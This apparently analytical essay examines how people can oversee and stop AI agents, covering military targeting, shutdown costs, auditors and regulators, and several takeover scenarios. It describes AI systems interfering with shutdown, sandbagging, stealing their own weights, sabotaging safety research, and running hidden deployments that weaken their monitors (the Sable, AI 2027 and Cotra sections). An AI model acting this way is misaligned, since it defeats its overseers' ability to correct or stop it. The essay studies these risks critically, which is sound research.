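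A patient agent would pass every stage with an excellent record, but staged approval would still slow it down. If the agent needed people to hand over control of hospitals, warehouses and power stations, it might have to spend months on supervised work in each before it had enough authority to abuse.

War leaves much less time for human oversight. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

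AI's role in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

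Sixty-three people working eight hours each could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, so a rate of 1,000 targets a day doesn't prove that nobody checked them properly. But if the officials are right that the intelligence was outdated, half an hour might not have helped, because a reviewer who relies on the same intelligence as the AI will tend to make the same mistake. Human approval adds protection only when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks and enough authority to say no.

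Governments have so far said more about whether a human takes part in decisions made with AI than about what that human needs to oversee them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Amodei, a human already makes the final decision, so the rule alone would change little.

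An army or a company that fears a faster rival also has a strong reason to shorten its reviews before it gives an AI more authority. Competition doesn't give it the same reason to shorten its reviews before it takes that authority away.

### Stopping

Who can stop an AI depends on where it runs. If a model runs only on machines its developer owns or rents, the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once. The data centre's operator can close the developer's account or cut the power, but switching off a whole building also stops other customers' programs. A customer can shut down its own agent and cancel that agent's passwords, but it can't stop anyone else's agents. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the downloaded copies. Each copy runs until the person who operates it, or the company that hosts it, turns it off.

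All of this assumes that the switch works, which some models have interfered with in tests, and that no rogue deployment is running elsewhere.

The clearest recent examples of humans stopping AI agents come from organisations that paused their own. The AI Security Institute halted its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents attacked real people during its tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing by about October 1, having tightened agents' access to the internet, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. Both decisions delayed some research, but no hospital or bank was relying on the tests.

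The calculation changes once many people depend on a system. Suppose a company gets an alarm that has a probability $p$ of being right. Switching the AI off costs $C$, and ignoring a real attack costs $H$. On average the company does better to switch off when

$$p>\frac{C}{H}$$

If an outage costs $1 million and an attack would cost $1 billion, the company should switch off even when there is only a 0.1% chance that the alarm is right. Suppose that a few years later the AI also runs the company's billing, deliveries and customer service, and an outage costs $100 million. The threshold is now 10%. An alarm with a 5% chance of being right would have led to a shutdown before, but now it leads to a meeting. (The numbers are invented.)

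An attack might also do more harm by then, since the AI would have access to more. That would lower the threshold for shutting it down again, but perhaps not far enough, because the company bears the whole cost of an outage while much of the harm from an attack may fall on other people. People can be reluctant to stop an AI even when very little is at stake, as when OpenAI's staff advised against stopping a test run in June.

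Governments face the same problem but have less room to improvise, because a tax office or an ambulance service can't close for a week. The workers who used to do the job by hand may have left, and the old software may no longer run. Maintaining a tested backup costs money, and the organisation may never need it, but it reduces $C$ and so makes it easier to act on an alarm that may be false.

Oversight of AI agents increasingly depends on AI. According to the AI Security Institute, one advanced agent typically monitors another. If both run on the same model and people discover a fault in it, they can't switch the model off everywhere without also losing the monitor.

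### Which powers could work in time

Several rules and commitments adopted since the summer of 2026 give outsiders more influence over AI companies. The table compares those outsiders with the people who already have direct control.

| Who | What they can do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, cloud companies and customers | Stop agents on systems they control | Minutes to days, once they decide to |
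| Outside assessors inside a company | See problems, warn the company and publish | A warning within days, a report later |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Check a company's controls | After the event, and they have yet to start |
| European Commission | Evaluate models, restrict their sale, fine companies | Months, on its record so far |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside assessors often used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and that such a test couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors have also worked under restrictive terms. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they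 had only the company's own internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Both companies have since changed their terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before the evaluators publish.

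Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, which somewhat overstates the assessors' power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, but METR is a nonprofit with no such power. Still, these assessors are the only outsiders in the table who might learn of a problem in time to stop it. When OpenAI's staff misjudged the message board in June, a second opinion from someone with access to the records could have saved weeks.

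The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a promise by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

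The companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards are settled. An internal safety team could act within hours if its company lets it stop a profitable system, but an auditor can at best find out beforehand if the team lacks that authority.

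Congress has moved at a similar pace. The Senate held a hearing on attacks by AI agents on September 30, 71 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Chris Painter testified there for METR (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the outsiders. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as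 soon as that month, about five months after the attack.

The threat of a fine may make companies more careful beforehand, which matters more than a fast response. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Restricting sales would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

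## Takeover scenarios and the physical steps they depend on

An AI attempting a takeover would have to get past the people who can stop it while securing electricity, chips, and people or machines to do the physical work. Several writers have tried to put these steps in order by writing stories with dates and invented companies. Such a scenario can show that a path is coherent or expose a step that nobody knows how to take, but it can't show how likely the path is.

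Every added detail makes a takeover story less likely. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being right. *AI 2027*, the best-known of these stories, had to include some final goal for its fictional AIs, and has them come to want the usual instrumental goals for their own sake. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, recalls in AXRP's podcast interview *50* (2026) that he gave that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

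Leaving out unlikely events is also a mistake. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who picks the most likely event for each month would never include one, even though the chance of at least one over five years is about 84%. Lifland also says that people find a scenario more real than an abstract argument, which is a good reason to write scenarios but also a reason to read them with caution.

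### Sable and machines that need no factories

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and tell the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's maker runs it overnight on 200,000 processors to test it on hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable avoids proving the hypothesis so that it doesn't attract attention, and finds a way to influence its own later training.

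After companies deploy Sable, it steals its own weights and runs a hidden copy on about 2,000 processors. Over the next five months it earns and steals money, befriends lonely people, promotes robotics and begins to sabotage rival AI projects. It then helps cause a pandemic. Because people depend on Sable for treatment, it can influence who survives. Robots replace many of the workers who die.

Throughout this time, Sable needs human workers and ordinary power stations. About three years after leaving the laboratory, it finally understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself, and it quickly becomes superintelligent. It then takes roughly a week of experiments to develop molecular factories that copy themselves using common elements from the air, perhaps as often as once an hour.

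Sable can't skip the physical step of making the first of these machines. A gram of material that doubled every hour would reach a million tonnes in 40 hours, if it didn't run out of energy or raw materials. At the yearly doubling that Binder calculates for robot factories, the same growth would take 40 years. Without molecular factories, Sable would still be dangerous and control many institutions, but it would have to expand at the speed of ordinary industry.

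Critics of such stories object that developing a new technology takes not only intelligence but also precise equipment, materials, experimental data and practice. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production. An AI that can master the board game Go in a day by playing against itself would still need physical experiments to learn how an unfamiliar material behaves.

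Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in their story by saying that molecular experiments are quick because the parts move tiny distances, and that an AI can run many at once. Living cells also prove that very small things can copy themselves. The F-35 is a poor comparison in one respect, since much of those 15 years went on politics and paperwork. But none of this supports a figure as low as a week. Short distances make each experiment faster, but we still don't know how many will fail, and the AI would first need laboratory equipment that works at this scale.

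Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses a milder version of the same claim, in which molecular nanotechnology arrives a year or two after a huge population of superhuman AIs starts inventing things. It calls for more thought about what building such technology would involve. A year or two leaves room for many more failures than a week does, but that timeline is still a guess about machines nobody has made.

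According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares intend only the story's ending as a prediction and the details as illustrations. They compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which you can predict that you will lose but not which moves it will make. The comparison works only if the two sides start with similar pieces. A grandmaster who starts a slow game with an extra queen would normally beat a stronger program, and humans start with a similar advantage because they control all the power stations. Sable has to be clever enough to overcome that advantage, and the story assumes that it is. A review in Lawfare likewise lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as a question the book leaves open.

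Some of the story's other assumptions matter less. In the book, Sable has a humanlike long-term memory and thinks in numbers rather than words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a retelling that replaced these features with those of a more capable version of today's language models, and reports that the plot still worked. Changing a scenario this way is useful because it shows which parts the danger doesn't depend on. No similar change has made the takeover work without either molecular machines or a great many robots.

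The world might also be better prepared if the story started later. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that extra time helps only if people use it to change course (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?"). They expect that even a massive effort to improve computer security probably wouldn't help much against an AI smarter than people. That may be true of a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one for its first three years, when it has to steal, hide and bargain. Better security could make all three harder.

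### AI 2027 and the robot build-up

In *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), the AIs use more ordinary technology and get more help from governments. In early 2027 the leading American company has nearly automated programming, and China steals its model. The company then uses AI to improve its AI, and within about a year it has a superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

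In the ending the team considered more likely, the committee continues the race. Industry grows explosively in 2028 as robots build more robots. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a treaty that appears to end the race but serves them both. By 2030 the AIs run nearly everything, and the people who are still supposed to approve decisions have little real power. The AIs then kill almost everyone.

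In a summary by AI 2027, the AI attacks after it has enough robots, which the American government helped to build because it wanted to industrialise quickly. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs are in no hurry and wait until they can almost certainly survive on their own.

This scenario therefore depends on building the robots. In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested converting car factories, which already make similar parts, to build them, as governments converted factories in wartime. Superintelligent AI would control the robots' movements. Until there were enough robots, it might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

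Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by another of the scenario's authors, describes the usual objection that two bottlenecks would spread the process over decades. A shortage of computing power could slow progress in AI, and factory construction and regulation could slow its effect on the economy. The post responds to the first point by arguing that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms.

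Better algorithms don't build factories, so the scenario relies mostly on the race, which gives both governments a reason to clear away permits and lend out their car plants. This is politically plausible, but the engineering would be very demanding. If manufacturers were still making humanoid robots at the 2025 rate of about 13,000 a year in late 2027, they would have to double production about every three months to reach 13 million a year by the middle of 2030. American aircraft production in the Second World War took about a year to double for the first time. An AI that designed better robots and managed the work well could double production faster than that, but doing it four times as fast, ten times in a row, is a lot to assume.

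Kokotajlo's team has moved its dates several times, in both directions. When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do all human thinking was 2027, and it had already slipped by publication. The team now mostly forecasts the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the team's forecasts slightly again.

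According to the August update, events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measure. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. If everything afterwards slipped in proportion, the scenario's ending would move from 2030 to 2031 or 2032.

That last step is less well supported than it appears, because the update checks the scenario against developments that have already had time to happen, such as AI's help with programming and the size of computing budgets. The robot build-up wasn't due until 2028, so it is untested. One political prediction has already failed, since China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which was predicted for mid-2026. The new forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments.

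In the scenario's other ending, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer kind of AI and succeeds. Lifland said the team also tried to write an ending in which solving the problem took much longer, but couldn't find political assumptions that made the longer delay seem realistic. That is weak evidence that a longer delay couldn't happen, but it does show how much the good ending depends on a short delay being enough.

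### A path through an AI company

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, proposed a path to takeover that needs no new machines at the start, because it begins inside an AI company that already owns the processors and pays for the electricity.

1. Agents set up a rogue deployment on the company's own computers.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to find it.
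3. The company keeps adding processors and training better models, and the hidden agents recruit those models.
4. The company hands over more of its research and operations to AI, until the hidden agents in effect control it and the development of later systems.
5. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on those systems, which lets the agents seize power over them too.

Cotra's widely repeated six-month estimate applies only to the first step, setting up a hidden and lasting deployment inside an AI company. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), she said that if agents couldn't already do this, they would quite likely be able to within six months, unless security improved dramatically. Six months from late August is about the end of February 2027. The estimate is about agents' ability, not whether they will use it, and it gives no dates for later steps. Some readers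 mistook it for a forecast of takeover within six months.

The estimate will be hard to check. If agents set up a deployment and nobody finds it, the public record will look the same as if they had never tried.

Cotra imagines that the deployment might start with 100 to 10,000 agents, few enough to go unnoticed among everything else a large company runs. The agents at Hugging Face were working towards a score on a fixed budget, so they had no obvious reason to keep running for years. Cotra answers that they had already begun to collect access and information for general use. A slightly more capable group might start new agents with no budget and no monitoring just to help it cheat, and these might outlast the original tasks. A narrow goal could plausibly produce a lasting organisation this way, but this part of the path has the least evidence. OpenAI's agents gained the necessary kind of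 access only briefly.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the possibility that AI research will speed up much later than Cotra fears. Cotra accepted that more time gives people more chances to notice, but doubted that taking twice as long would necessarily get the agents caught. Whether she is right depends on how the chance of discovery changes over time. If people have a 5% chance of finding the deployment each month, they have a 46% chance of finding it within a year and a 71% chance within two, so delay helps a lot. If the monthly chance starts at 5% but halves every six months because newer models hide better, those figures fall to 37% and 44%, and the second year adds little.

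The AI Security Institute's finding that models are getting harder to monitor makes the second case more realistic than it would have seemed a year ago. But a growing deployment uses more electricity and processors, and more of the company's staff encounter its work. That should make it easier to find, at least until the agents control the records people would check.

This path requires no construction at the start, but it still depends on physical supplies. The hidden agents need people to keep delivering chips, repairing cooling systems and generating power, which people will do as long as they believe they are serving the company. In the last step, the agents also need weapons or machines that AI systems already control. The time needed for this step depends on how quickly armies hand over that control, and Cotra's six months don't include it.

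### When people hand over control themselves

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI escaping, plotting or even wanting power. It would happen through changes that may each look sensible to whoever makes them. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Governments come to depend less on taxes from workers and on human soldiers and officials. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, and gives them more of their advice.

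Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need citizens who will work and fight. If machines can fill all these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and it becomes harder for them to regain it through the means they still have, such as votes and laws.

This path still needs robots and automated factories, because people have a strong bargaining position as long as they run the power stations. But nobody has to build the robots and factories in secret, since owners pay for them, officials issue the permits and banks lend the money. Industrial inertia therefore slows the process without protecting people from the result. The path has no deadline, so a five-year wait for a turbine doesn't stop it. Inertia may even make things worse later, because it also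 slows any attempt to reverse the change.

One objection is that people would still own the machines and could vote to keep them under control. If the AI systems did what their owners wanted, the result might be a few extremely powerful people, which would be bad but wouldn't be an AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition limits what owners can choose. A company that insists on human decisions loses to one that doesn't, and a government may fear losing to rival governments in the same way.

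The history of oil states has evidence for both sides. Governments funded by oil revenue need less from their citizens and have often listened to them less. But Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Institutions that are already strong can apparently survive a loss of citizens' economic bargaining power. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a world in which no state needs its people.

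Slow adoption gives people time to set rules before they lose influence, so the argument that inertia gives no protection holds only if they don't use that time. But no single event makes it clear when to act. A firm that replaces its accounts department with AI is doing nothing unusual, unlike a hidden deployment, which is evidence of wrongdoing once someone finds it.

The sudden and gradual paths are compatible. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI to surpass people in every field in roughly five years unless something changes, and considers extinction possible by either path. A society that had already handed most of its decisions to AI would also be much easier for a power-seeking agent to take over.

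### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. It then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

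RAND concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

If any of these were missing, the team thought, the attempt would fail.

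RAND's requirement that the AI have extinction as an objective fits badly with instrumental convergence, which predicts danger even from agents with no hostility toward people. In the last part of the Sable story, people might die because the AI's industry overheats the planet. The requirement makes more sense for an attack within a few years using existing means, where someone would have to hunt down the survivors, than for an AI that has already taken control and is rebuilding the world for another purpose.

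Critics of the RAND study replied that killing everyone was the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely do so. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people out of a Dutch population of some nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to do anything else. Critics also objected that the study examined three known dangers, while a superintelligence might use something else.

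The reply about control is convincing because RAND studied extinction, and its findings give little reassurance about takeover. The objection about unknown methods is weaker because anyone could raise it against any study and no evidence could refute it.

Rotterdam also shows that such a victory depends on a frightening threat. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb other cities. An AI that can only send messages has to get hold of something equally frightening. The occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting, and a worldwide takeover might leave no country in that position. While the occupation lasted, however, Dutch officials and workers kept the trains and factories running for Germany, which didn't need to replace them first.

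### Whether an AI needs its own industry first

The scenarios disagree most about this last point. The table compares them at the moment when people lose control.

| Scenario | Who does the physical work at that point | When the AI can do without people |
|---|---|---|
| Sable | People, with a growing number of robots | After about three years, with molecular machines |
| *AI 2027* | Mostly robots | Before it kills people in 2030 |
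| Through an AI company | People who think they work for the company | Later, with no date given |
| Gradual disempowerment | Machines that people chose to install | By the end, without any AI having planned it |

In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Such a population would need robots to repair the power grid and mine quartz, as well as AI that can run chip factories. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would soon lose its electricity. But Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while they still needed people for important physical jobs.

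An AI that caused human extinction would need an independent industrial base, but one that took control of humanity might not. Much of the disagreement about speed comes from using "takeover" for both outcomes. An AI that has to build the base first is limited by how quickly industry can be built and doubled. An AI that can rule through existing workers avoids most of that wait.

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would need to build robotic infrastructure before killing everyone. In this scenario, humanoid robots would operate machines designed for people, and chip factories would be the main difficulty. The post suggests that the work may take around a year, and that the AI would be most vulnerable to attack during this period. A year looks much too short unless the AI gets existing chip factories intact,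 because people need four or five years to build one advanced factory. The builders would also have to stay hidden or trusted throughout.

People disagree about how long self-sufficiency would take. In a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra said it was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they agree that thinking will probably be automated before all physical work is, and both would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots.

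Lee's view comes from reporting on robots. When he visited a company that makes small delivery robots, it seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later it was much bigger but still far from everywhere, although the technology didn't seem to be missing anything. Lee expects humanoid robots to need another 10 to 20 years after the first prototype that can do everything a person can, because they also have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair. He adds that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

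Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of this unwritten knowledge because automating such jobs is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She suspects that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful almost at once.

Building the robot bodies would still take time. If manufacturers doubled their annual production of humanoid robots every year from 13,000 in 2025, and none wore out, there would be about 100 million by the end of 2037. If the robots broke down after a week, far fewer would be working by then. The 2037 date is much closer to Cotra's ten years than to Lee's fifty, so the two mostly disagree about whether such doubling will start soon and continue, and whether the robots will be good enough.

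Until then an AI would have to rely on people. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of workers. She worries about the point at which it takes only thousands, because an AI might then manage with a small group that it had bribed or threatened. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low while robots still can't do everything, because the remaining jobs, such as fixing a jammed machine at a mine in Chile, are scattered around the world.

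Critics of takeover scenarios doubt that an AI could get tens of millions of people to work for it. Leaders such as Napoleon won followers through personal presence and past successes, and an AI on a screen might inspire much less loyalty. An AI that paid its helpers could have its bank accounts frozen, and one that held territory could face a blockade.

Most people who keep the power on do it because it is their job, not out of devotion to anyone, and they would probably continue if their orders came from a system that had quietly taken over their company. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs no smarter than people could still win by outnumbering them and controlling more resources. Such AIs could use human allies to rent computers and own property for them. This would require many ordinary arrangements, but only a few people would need to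 know what they were helping.

The critics have a better case if the AI acts openly. Once people know a hostile system is in charge, workers at power stations and chip factories can refuse to work, and it doesn't take many of them to cause a blackout. The AI could threaten them, as human regimes have threatened large populations, but it would need soldiers or armed robots to carry out the threats, so it would again have to rely on people or build machines.

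If a takeover means control that people can no longer reverse, an AI that still needs human workers may not have achieved one. The workers could in principle reverse its control by all stopping work together. In practice they would have to find out what had happened, trust each other and organise, possibly through phones and networks that the AI controlled. They would also be cutting off their own electricity. The AI might therefore keep control for years, but it would remain vulnerable to a strike, unlike an AI with its own factories.

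The AI's best plan would then be the one in *AI 2027*, which is to use the time when it still depends on people to end that dependence. Cotra gives reasons to think that people would help. A later post of hers in Planned Obsolescence distinguishes the point when AI can just barely produce chips and power without people from the point when people only get in the way. She expects AI to pass both points in AI research first, and companies to then spread it through production because doing so is profitable. By the second point, she writes, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

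An AI that expected this would have little reason to risk a strike or a blackout by acting early, unless its developers were likely to replace it or a rival AI might take over first. In the Sable story, the AI acts while it still needs human workers because it fears rivals.
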